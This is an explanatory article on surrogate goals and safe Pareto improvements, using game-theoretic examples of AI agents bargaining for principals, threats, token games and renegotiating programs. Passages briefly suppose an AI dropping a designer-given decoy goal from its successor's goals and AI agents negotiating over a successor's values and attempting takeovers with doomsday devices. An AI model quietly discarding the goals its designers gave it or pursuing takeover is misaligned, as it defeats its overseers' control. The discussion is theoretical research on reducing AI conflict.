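# Testing surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements with learning agents

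## What are surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, and why test them on trained agents?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent acting for them, so that threats against the agent target this goal instead of something the person cares about. A safe Pareto improvement, a broader idea from game theory, is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Both ideas grew out of research on conflict between AI systems, which may come to negotiate for people, companies or states and threaten each other in the process.

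Threateners usually want a concession. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target suffers the harm, the threatener loses something by inflicting it, and the dispute remains unresolved. Both would have been better off if they had bargained in the same way, with the same odds of getting what they wanted, but failure had done less damage.

### Alice, Bob and the burnt money

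*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a business rivalry. Here is a similar case with numbers. Bob owns a business and has handed some of its decisions to an AI agent. Bob is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and the agent is the target of the threat. Alice, the threatener, wants Bob's business out of a local market that is worth 60 to each of them (in thousands of dollars, say). She threatens to spend 10 on negative advertising that would do Bob 60 worth of damage if the agent refuses to leave. This is the default threat, the one she would make if there were no surrogate goals. Suppose she always follows through, and the agent gives in half the time.

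Alice then expects ½ × 60 − ½ × 10 = 25. Bob loses either the market or his reputation, and each loss is worth 60 to him.

Now Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, which makes it mind Alice burning 9 units of her own money exactly as much as her spending 10 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent still gives in half of the time.

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses, Alice follows through | Expected result |
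|---|---|---|---|
| Default threat (advertisements) | Alice 60, Bob −60 | Alice −10, Bob −60 | Alice 25, Bob −60 |
| Surrogate threat (burning money) | Alice 60, Bob −60 | Alice −9, Bob 0 | Alice 25.5, Bob −30 |

Bob's whole gain comes from the cases where his agent refuses. He still loses the market half the time, and Baumann acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the method does nothing about resources lost to extortion. Alice's gain is tiny, but it gives her a reason to switch. If the fire cost her 10 as well, she would be indifferent between the two threats and might carry on with the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could also encourage her to switch by making his agent less willing to give in to default threats. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, she then faces an agent that handles those threats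 differently from how Bob wanted.

Bob's agent must sometimes hand over a market worth 60 to prevent a fire that would cost him nothing. At that moment Bob would much rather it refused, but if it always did, Alice would lose 9 on each attempt and go back to advertising. If the agent gives in to the fire threat with probability *q*, Alice expects 60*q* − 9(1 − *q*), which beats her old 25 only if *q* is above 34/69, or about 49.3%. With these numbers, a drop of one percentage point in how often the agent gives in is enough to send her back to advertising. A cheaper fire leaves more room for error (at a cost of 5, the threshold falls to about 46%), but it also makes threatening Bob more attractive in the first place.

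### Why they can't just settle

In game theory, a *game* is a list of players, the actions open to each, and each player's *payoff* for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much the player likes the result. One result is a *Pareto improvement* on another if no player likes it less. Usually at least one player must also like it more, but Oesterheld and Conitzer drop that requirement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row is a Pareto improvement even if the agent doesn't give in exactly half the time. If it gives in nine times out of ten, Alice's payoff rises from 53 to 53.1 and Bob's from −60 to −54. The improvement is called "safe" because it holds however the bargaining would have gone.

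Some games are simple enough that players don't need this kind of safety. An action is *strictly dominated* if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is strictly dominated by defecting, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Removing the dominated action for both players leaves only mutual defection, so they can predict what would happen without a deal and see that a deal to cooperate would be better.

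Threats don't reduce so neatly, because they tend to have several equilibria. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the difficulty with Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve. In their version, both get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one where they dare. A coin toss between the two would be worth 3 to each player on average, but a player who expects the other to swerve expects 5 and turns it down. If both think this way, no deal is acceptable to both, and they may well both dare and get −9. Asking the players what they expect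 doesn't help much, since each does better by claiming to be certain that the other will swerve.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems describes a threat game with the same structure. In one equilibrium, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse, so the threatener makes no threat. If each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the target refuses the threat and the threatener carries it out.

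Bob could try to pay Alice not to make the threat. If both knew that the agent gives in half the time, a payment of 40 would suit them both, since Alice would get more than the 25 she expects from the threat and Bob would lose less than the 60 he expects to lose. But suppose Alice thinks the agent gives in nine times out of ten, and Bob thinks it gives in one time in ten. Alice expects 53 from the threat, so she turns down the 40. Bob thinks the threat is worth −3 to her, so he expects her never to make it and sees no reason to pay. Both can be sincere. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, any fixed payment has to match an estimate of how the bargaining would otherwise go, while the surrogate goal needs no such estimate, because the agent does what it would have done anyway. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, regards this as a main attraction of safe Pareto improvements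 generally, since even advanced AI systems might never agree on what a fair split is.

Or Bob could have his agent refuse all threats. If Alice believes it and stays home, both end up at 0. That is better for Bob than −30, but Alice loses 25 as bargaining power shifts from her to him, so she has good reason to resist. She may have committed to following through before she learned of Bob's policy, in which case the advertisements run and Bob is back at −60. Baumann calls policies like Bob's "threatener-hostile" and worries that threateners would punish them as a deterrent. The punishment would harm Bob's real interests, since harm to those is what could deter him while he is still deciding. Baumann doesn't rule out refusal, but he suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any later punishment for a tougher policy also falls on the harmless target.

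### Commitment and delegation

All of this assumes that the parties believe each other. Once Bob's agent has refused, the advertisements would cost Alice 10 and gain her nothing, so if she considered only future consequences, she would not run them. Her threat therefore needs a *credible commitment*, something that gives the other side reason to believe she will do what she says. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists a few ways to make one, such as building a reputation by repeatedly following through, or removing one's own option to back down.

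Bob has a similar problem, because Alice has to believe that his agent really will pay to stop a fire. If she suspects a bluff, she will threaten what Bob actually cares about, and he will be no better off for having the surrogate goal, though in Baumann's view no worse off either. An agent that already has the goal also has an incentive to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

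Delegation makes this easier because Bob doesn't have to change his own preferences, which people can hardly do at will. He only has to instruct an agent, openly and in advance. The agent could be a human on a contract, but it is increasingly software. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI models interviewed the company's San Francisco employees in December 2025 about which belongings they might want to trade, then did all the dealing for them in a classified marketplace for one week. The trades presumably involved no threats, but they had the structure the theory needs, with agents bargaining on behalf of principals.

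### Where the ideas came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The idea that an agent can benefit from changing its own preferences is older. The Effective Altruism Foundation credits it to Raub, who in 1990 applied what he called preference adaptation to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

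Baumann published the first post on surrogate goals in 2017 and coined the term. His example is an agent that fears being killed and decides to care as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Spheres this specific don't appear by themselves, so the new goal doesn't affect the agent's behavior until someone makes a threat.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently arrived at a similar device and rejected it. He was worried about outcomes worse than extinction, including those where an error flips the sign of an AI's goals and it pursues what it was supposed to avoid. One could add a decoy to the AI's goals by making it regard an arbitrary string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst possible thing. An extortionist, or an AI with flipped goals, would then produce only harmless pieces of paper. Yudkowsky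 objects that the AI would see that the string is a danger only because its goals mention it, and would leave it out of its successor's goals. Baumann agrees that this incentive exists but thinks it is manageable, for instance if the agent also cares about keeping its modified goals.

Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized the idea in a 2021 conference paper and a longer journal article. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or yield. By default the commissions send armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as the war would have been. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the commissions play the new game as they would have played the old one. If they do, a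 harmless stand-off replaces the war, and every outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

Surrogate goals are thus one kind of safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni describes another, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but agree that if talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. He cites single combat as a historical precedent, though he warns that the analogy is imperfect.

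### From theory to trained agents

In theory, giving an agent a surrogate goal means adding a term to its utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes for it. Nobody can do that to a modern AI system, because its dispositions come from training and no line of code lists its goals. The agents discussed here are mostly built on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers have indirect tools for shaping their behaviour. *Prompting* means writing instructions into the text the model receives, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent without anyone supplying the right answer.

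The Effective Altruism Foundation asked early on how a trained agent would come to adopt a suitable surrogate goal at all. DiGiovanni's account makes this somewhat easier because the agent doesn't need new preferences in any deep sense. It only needs to give in equally often to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible default threat whose cost to the threatener is in a fixed ratio to the surrogate's (10 to 9 in Bob's case). He calls this concession equivalence, and experimenters can measure it because it is a property of behaviour.

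A trained target may have to treat the two threats almost exactly alike, as Alice's threshold of 49.3% shows. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published a test of whether language models do this. They knew of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements.

The disposition may not survive further training. Each time the agent gives in to a fire threat, Bob loses 60 that he would have kept if it had refused that threat. Training that scored the agent on Bob's result from each threat separately would therefore reward it for refusing. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection, except that the pressure comes from the training process and doesn't require the agent to reason its way to refusing.

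The threatener may not switch to threatening the surrogate goal. Alice would gain half a unit by switching, and only if she notices the surrogate goal, believes in it and calculates the gain. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote both threats into their scenarios, so no threatener in their experiment had to choose between them. They suggest, among other things, that future work measure how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

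## When is deflection guaranteed to leave nobody worse off?

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove their guarantee for principals who can't assign probabilities to how the bargaining will go. Each principal has a representative whose judgement they trust more than their own, and by default they tell it to play the game as well as it can. The principals can instead give the representatives a different game, by ruling out some actions and telling them to value the outcomes differently. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to get at least as much from it as they would by default, measured by their actual preferences. The principals need this certainty because, without probabilities, they can't work out whether a new game would be better on average.

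Instructions in this set-up are public and binding, and a principal can make theirs conditional on the other's. Being able to do so matters in the paper's main example, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

### The Demand Game

In the desert dispute described earlier, each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. The first number in each cell of Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoff table is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

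| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Going without an army is strictly dominated, since either armed option gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does. That leaves the top left quarter of the table, where if both countries make demands, they go to war and each gets −3. The bottom right quarter, where neither country has an army, has the same payoffs except that each country gets 1 if both make demands.

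The countries instruct their commissions to choose only between the two unarmed options and to value an unarmed clash at −3. This gives each commission a surrogate goal, because it now tries to avoid a clash that does its own country no harm. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now clash without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If they would have reached any of the other three results, they now reach the unarmed version of it, which gives each country the same payoff.

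### The two assumptions

The last two sentences assume that the commissions play the new game just as they would have played the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two more general assumptions.

The first assumption is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action from the game doesn't change what they do. One can apply this repeatedly, since removing one action may make another one dominated. Game theorists rarely dispute the assumption for a game that people play once. It becomes implausible if the representatives play the same game many times or can make further commitments of their own, and Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude both cases. They also don't remove actions that are never better and only sometimes worse than another, because the result can then depend on the order of removal.

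The second assumption is that, once representatives have removed all strictly dominated actions, they play isomorphic games in the same way, apart from the names of the actions. Two games are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second by relabelling actions and changing each player's payoffs from *v* to *mv* + *b*. Here *m* is positive, and both *m* and *b* are fixed for each player but can differ between players. Changing payoffs this way is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It doesn't affect which gambles a player prefers, so a player who cares only about payoffs has no reason to act differently.

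People do respond to other things, though. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's focal points, where players often coordinate on an option because its label stands out. A commission might find it easier to insist on the desert when no soldiers are involved, even if its contract punishes a clash just as severely. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context matters, it belongs in the description of the game and would have to be translated along with the actions. The theorem then still holds, but there are fewer cases where anyone can be confident that its assumption does. Whether trained agents satisfy that assumption is an empirical question.

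A smaller problem arises in games like Rock–Paper–Scissors, where several relabellings of the actions give back the same game. If the second assumption covered every relabelling, a player who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper. The assumption therefore requires only that play match under one of them. The principals don't need to know which one, because all isomorphisms between two games have the same effect on payoffs.

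To show that the two assumptions are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives who own a book. It has one page for each possible game without dominated actions, with isomorphic games sharing a page, and each page recommends an action. A representative removes the dominated actions from its game, finds the matching page, translates the recommended action into the game's own labels and plays it. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions even if the book's advice is terrible. Even if the book recommended war on every page where war is possible, the unarmed version of the Demand Game would still be a safe improvement.

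### Outcome correspondences

An *outcome correspondence* between two games is a claim of the form "if the representatives would reach result *a* in the first game, they would reach one of these results in the second". The list may contain one result or several. If it is empty, the claim is that *a* never happens. One can reverse a correspondence, or chain two if the second starts with the game where the first ended.

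The proof for the Demand Game chains two correspondences in this way. By the first assumption, the full game corresponds to the game with only the armed options, where each armed result is matched to itself and every other result to an empty list. By the second assumption, the armed game corresponds to the unarmed game that the commissions receive, since the two are isomorphic (with *m* = 1 and *b* = 0). Together, these give a correspondence from the original game to the new one, and no principal's real payoff falls between a result in the original game and its match in the new one.

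Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a new game is a safe Pareto improvement exactly when there is a correspondence under which no principal's payoff ever falls. Anyone who claims that a game is such an improvement is therefore also claiming something about how play in the two games is related, and an experiment could show that claim to be false. Oesterheld and Conitzer later studied this kind of inference more abstractly in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025).

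### When only one side changes its instructions

Unlike in the Demand Game, Alice changes nothing when Bob adopts a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of improvement *unilateral* and illustrate it with two robots that share a resource. Each robot picks Project 1 or Project 2, and they do better on the same project, but their owners disagree about which. Robot 1 also chooses whether to steal from the resource, and Robot 2 chooses whether to control access tightly or leave it free. Stealing is always better for Robot 1's owner, so by default Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 controls access, but the choice of project is hard.

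Oesterheld and Conitzer have Robot 1's owner publicly forbid stealing. Tight control then pays nothing, so Robot 2 switches to free access.

| Projects chosen (Robot 1, Robot 2) | Default: stealing and tight control | New: no stealing, free access | Payoff Robot 1 is told to play for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

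Both owners gain in every row. Robot 2's owner always gains exactly 1, and this constant shift leaves Robot 2 facing the same problem as before. Robot 1's owner gains different amounts in different rows, and with her true payoffs the new game would not be isomorphic to the old one. Robot 2's owner might then worry that the new game favours Project 1. Robot 1's owner removes that worry by having her robot play for the old payoffs, listed in the last column.

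So one side can produce a safe improvement alone only if the other side's payoffs happen to match in the way the guarantee requires, because neither side changes them.

### Token games

In both examples, somebody has to believe that a representative is pursuing goals its principal doesn't share. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions. Such insight is sometimes available for software, but it seems impossible to get for a cabinet or a board of directors.

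Their alternative is a *token game*. The players first commit to take particular real actions for each combination of moves in the game. They then write down their moves in private and reveal them together. The moves have no consequences of their own, and anyone can check them against the real actions to see whether the players kept the commitment. A court could enforce it, or the players could keep it to protect their reputations. Nobody needs to inspect anyone's goals, because the players want the token game's payoffs for their own sake. They can even play it themselves, without representatives.

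Sauerberg and Oesterheld later extended the method by also letting players pay each other. Their first example, *Chicken with Concede*, is the game of Chicken described earlier, except that Player 2 has a third option, to concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

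Conceding always gives Player 2 nothing, while swerving gives at least 1. Concede is therefore strictly dominated, and by the first assumption one can cross it out. What is left is ordinary Chicken. The players agree to play this token game instead:

| | Player 2: token dare | Player 2: token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1: token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

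The token game replaces each payoff *v* in ordinary Chicken with 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. Since the rule is the same for every cell, the two games are isomorphic, and by the second assumption the players dare and swerve just as they would in ordinary Chicken. For instance, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. In that equilibrium, each player expects about 2.67 from ordinary Chicken and 3.83 from the token game.

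The rule moves every payoff halfway towards 5, the most either player can get in ordinary Chicken, so no payoff falls. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, and every other payoff rises.

The players still have to produce these payoffs with real actions:

- If Player 1 announces a dare and Player 2 a swerve, Player 1 really dares and Player 2 really concedes, for 8 and 0. Player 1 then pays Player 2 3 units, which leaves 5 and 3.
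- If the announcements are the other way round, Player 2 again concedes, and Player 1 pays 5. That leaves 3 and 5.
- If both announce a swerve, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4, so each ends up with 4.
- If both announce a dare, they draw lots between both really daring and both really swerving. To get −2 on average, they must crash with probability 5/12 and swerve with probability 7/12.

This safe improvement depends on Concede, even though nobody would choose that action in the original game. Concede gives the players a total of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken gives them more than 6. Without it there would be no surplus to share, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that ordinary Chicken has no safe improvement of this type.

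The lottery looks perverse, but it keeps announcing a dare risky. If the players instead agreed to swerve whenever both announced a dare, each would get 3 after two dares, daring would never be worse than swerving, and the second assumption would no longer apply. For the players to bargain as they would have done, two dares must lead to a bad outcome, and in this kind of token game the players must actually suffer it. A surrogate goal avoids this harm. In the Demand Game, the commissions dread the clash, but it doesn't hurt the countries. An earlier kind of token game, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's work, has the same advantage. The representatives play the armed game with tokens, and when both demand, the countries peacefully refrain. This works only if the representatives mind two token demands as much as a war, which brings back the need to inspect their goals.

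Other token games would also have worked, such as ordinary Chicken with 1 added to every payoff. A player who is sure that the other will swerve would prefer that version, since it raises their payoff from 5 to 6. The players may therefore disagree about which safe improvement to adopt.

### When do such improvements exist?

An isomorphism relates each player's new payoffs to their old ones by a straight-line function. If an outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is already *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that nothing the players could do would make one of them better off without making the other worse off, a safe improvement must leave its payoffs unchanged. If there are two such outcomes with different payoffs, each player's function has two fixed points, so it can't change any of that player's payoffs.

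In plain token games between two players, the answer usually depends only on how many of the surviving results are Pareto-optimal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) proves that an improvement always exists if none are, and that no improvement exists beyond agreeing on one result if two or more different ones are. If exactly one is, the answer depends on whether that result is at the top or bottom of each player's range. The players don't need payments here, but they may need lotteries. In the paper's example of two countries disputing a seaway, one real outcome gives payoffs of 8 and −1, and another gives −1 and 8. Choosing the first outcome with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 yields 5 and 2 on average, which is one of the token payoffs they need.

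Letting players burn money helps in a few more games, even though burning only destroys value. It can help when one player's payoffs must stay the same while the other's rise, but every real action that helps the second player also helps the first. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, payoffs of 4 for Player 1 and 0 for Player 2 have to become 5 and 0. The players can achieve this by choosing actions that give them 5 each, after which Player 2 burns all 5. In two-player games, the improvements that burning adds never benefit both players.

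Payments between the players help far more, because then only the players' total payoff matters. A safe improvement exists whenever no surviving result has the highest total that the full game allows. One can also exist when some surviving results do have that total, provided one player gets the same payoff in all of them, this is that player's best or worst surviving payoff, and the player has at least one different surviving payoff. In a version of Chicken where Player 1 gets 6 rather than 5 for daring alone, that result has the highest total, 7. A token game with payments can then move Player 1's other payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6 without changing Player 2's, and this doesn't require a dominated action.

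Ordinary Chicken fails this test because three of its four results share the highest total, 6, but divide it differently between the players. Suppose, however, that the players promise that if both announce a dare, they will avoid the crash and each pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each player would still end up at −9, but the holder would collect 24. The players sell this security to an outsider before they play and keep the proceeds. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to 2/3 for it. At that price, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in Chicken.

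With a willing buyer, such a scheme works in nearly every game. It fails only if the surviving results all have the same total and no removed result has a higher one. The buyer is making a bet, though, and may lose money. The sale also must not change how the players play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players make no other commitments beforehand, the buyer can't influence them, and they don't learn from the price. To keep them from learning from it, the price could stay in escrow until they have played.

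Finding an improvement can be much harder than checking whether one would be useful. Deciding whether changed goals can produce one is NP-complete even for two players, so no known method is fast on all large games. The same holds for improvements in which players only promise not to take certain actions. But linear programming, a standard technique, finds the answer quickly for token games with lotteries, with or without burning or payments.

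### How often do they exist in random games?

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether a safe improvement exists and how much the best one adds to the players' combined payoff, assuming all surviving results are equally likely.

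| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Mean gain in combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one result | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one result, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |
| Changed goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Changed goals, with copies of actions allowed | 7.4% | 0.048 |
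| Changed goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |

Token games with payments offer improvements in far more games than the other methods do. However, in 33% of all games, the improvement they offer benefits only one player, and these games make up 71% of the ones they improve. They can make both players strictly better off in about 13% of games. The results were similar when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew payoffs from a normal distribution. They also tried a stronger version of the first assumption, which removes any action that some random mixture of other actions always beats. This raised the share of games with an improvement for every method, with relative increases of 11% to 54%.

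Changed goals, the method closest to surrogate goals, work least often; even agreeing on one result works slightly more often. But with changed goals, the two players favour different improvements in only 0.2% of games, compared with 8.4% for token games with payments.

The 6.4% is also a poor guide to how often surrogate goals could help against threats. A table of random numbers contains a harmless copy of the conflict only by chance, whereas Bob can create one by making his agent care about almost anything that Alice could destroy at a loss to herself.

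### Concession equivalence

Bob's plan doesn't quite satisfy the two assumptions. The first doesn't rule out the advertisements, because Alice gets 60 if his agent gives in to either threat, so the fire is better for her only when the agent refuses. The second doesn't apply because the games with and without the surrogate goal aren't isomorphic. In both games, Alice gets 0 if she makes no threat and 60 if the agent gives in, so her payoffs can't be rescaled, but her payoff from a refused threat changes from −10 to −9. The games would be isomorphic if that payoff stayed at −10, but then she would have no reason to prefer the fire.

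*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines a safe Pareto improvement more broadly, as any transformation of the players' strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were. In the paper's model, the strategies are computer programs that respond to each other, and the transformation changes each player's program separately. One of the paper's constructions, *renegotiation*, doesn't require giving anyone new goals. The programs compute what the original programs would have done and, if the result would be wasteful, switch to something better for both players.

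Suppose that without a surrogate goal, Alice makes her threat with probability *t* and the agent gives in with probability *q*. With the surrogate goal, suppose Alice threatens the fire whenever she would have threatened the advertisements, makes the same demand, and the agent gives in with the same probability *q*. On average, Alice gains *t*(1 − *q*) from the change and Bob gains 60*t*(1 − *q*). Neither number can be negative, so changing both strategies in this way is a safe Pareto improvement for every *t* and *q*.

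Bob can make only the agent's half of the change, which DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. The fixed ratio between the costs of the two threats matters because threats come in different sizes. If the agent treats 9 burned like 10 spent on advertisements, it should treat 18 burned like 20 spent. If it minded the burning of any amount equally, Alice could get the market by threatening to burn a single banknote.

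Alice is no worse off only if concession equivalence holds quite precisely. The margin of about 0.7 percentage points found earlier was for an agent that gives in half the time. For one that gives in 90% of the time, the margin is only about 0.14 percentage points. Bob can tolerate a much larger deviation, since he gains from every threat that moves to the fire and fails.

A one-sided surrogate goal is only an approximate safe Pareto improvement because the other half of the change is up to Alice. The goal's benefit to Bob depends on two things about her that he doesn't control.

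Whether Bob gains from the surrogate goal depends partly on how often Alice makes threats. If his agent gives in half the time, he loses an average of 30 per surrogate threat and 60 per default threat, so he still gains unless the number of threats doubles. If the agent gives in 90% of the time, 11% more threats are enough to cancel his gain. When the agent gives in between 13.0% and 14.3% of the time, the surrogate goal leads to threats that would never have happened, because Alice gains from threatening the fire but not from threatening the advertisements. At 14%, for example, Bob loses nothing without the surrogate goal and an average of 8.4 with it. If the fire were cheaper for Alice, she would have a stronger reason to switch, and this range would be wider.

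Alice may also change what she demands. Suppose she reasons that refusals have become less harmful and asks for a second market worth another 60 to Bob. If his agent still gives in half the time, he expects to lose 60, the same as before he adopted the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni describes surrogate goals as preserving each party's demands and bargaining power, but only with all else equal. He sets aside whether parties who expect such a scheme would bargain differently from the start, which also affects whether they would want to join it.

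It is also sometimes unclear which default threat a surrogate threat should match. Oesterheld and colleagues mention situations with a third player whom a simple surrogate threat would not affect. For example, if the advertisements would also hurt Bob's supplier, Bob's agent might give in partly for the supplier's sake. A fire would not hurt the supplier, so it is hard to say how often the agent should give in when threatened with one.

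## Does a guaranteed improvement give each party a reason to take part?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone adopts it. Whether each party wants to adopt it is a separate question, because joining may change how the others bargain. DiGiovanni lists three risks:

- Other participants may bargain harder, since failure now costs them less.
- Parties that stay out may bargain harder against those that join.
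- Everyone may want some improvement, but each may insist on a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem* (SPI is short for safe Pareto improvement).

A party can naturally address the first risk by joining only on condition that the other participants don't bargain harder as a result. This condition doesn't constrain outsiders, so the party also needs some reason to believe that outsiders won't treat it worse for joining. The main results on these risks come from a model in which the parties can check such conditions exactly.

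### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, two players simultaneously submit computer programs that play an ordinary game for them. Each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. In 1984, McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting a different one.

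Reading code doesn't prevent all bargaining failures, though. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* illustrates this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

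Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that picks its own principal's slot, but switches if the opposing program always picks the other slot. The best reply is to submit a program that always picks one's own slot. If both principals do this, one assistant picks Slot 1, the other picks Slot 2, and nobody meets. Each principal made the best choice given what they believed, but both were wrong about the other.

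These players, unlike the principals in Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, have definite beliefs about each other's programs and maximize their expected payoff, so they will join a scheme only if they expect joining to increase their payoff.

### A renegotiation program, step by step

DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. Under its original program, A demands a 50% share of the successor's values, whatever B does. Under its original program, B demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

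Now suppose that each agent puts its original program inside a renegotiation program. A's works like this:

1. It reads B's code to see whether B also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it simply runs A's original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done against each other. Here, B would have triggered the device.
3. It looks for a replacement that is better for both, and compares A's proposal with B's. In this case, both propose that the agents attempt their takeovers without doomsday devices.
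4. Since the proposals match, it plays A's part in the replacement. If they had differed, the original result would have stood and the device would have gone off.

The only change is that the device is gone. Neither demand depends on whether the other side renegotiates, so A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. They still fail to agree, so they fight.

### Why renegotiating needn't cost anything

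DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under an assumption about beliefs, a player never expects to do worse by turning their program into a renegotiation program. When A does this, there are three possible cases. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, A's acts as the original would have. If B's program renegotiates but proposes a different replacement, the original result stands. If the proposals match, A gets something at least as good as the original result.

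This argument assumes that B doesn't punish A for being willing to renegotiate. When no renegotiation happens, B's program must respond to A's new program exactly as it would have to the old one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé find it implausible that B would do otherwise, since A's old and new programs treat B identically in that case. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

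DiGiovanni has since reported an objection to this kind of assumption, which he credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. An agent that tailors its demands to the details of the other side's program may be exploitable, so it might instead use a crude criterion, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. If B demands more from everyone who does, A loses by taking part, even though A's program treats B the same as before. This is the second of the three risks, and the theorem excludes it by assumption.

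### A floor without agreement on the improvement

Renegotiation as described so far fails if the proposals don't match. After the assistants pick different slots, one may propose Slot 1 and the other Slot 2, which brings the principals back to their original dispute.

The solution in the program-games paper is to let each program specify a set of replacements that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects a result that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. The players have to use the same rule, but this shouldn't cause another dispute, because a player who dislikes the rule can adjust their set to get the result they would have got under a different one.

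In the scheduling example, the first assistant could accept any result that gives the second principal at most 1. This includes Slot 3 and Slot 1, its own principal's favourite. The second assistant could likewise accept any result that gives the first principal at most 1. Both sets include Slot 3, so the principals meet then and get 1 each instead of 0. Accepting Slot 3 doesn't stop the first assistant from getting something better. If the second assistant had also accepted Slot 1, the rule could have picked it, giving the first principal 3 and the second the same 1 as Slot 3.

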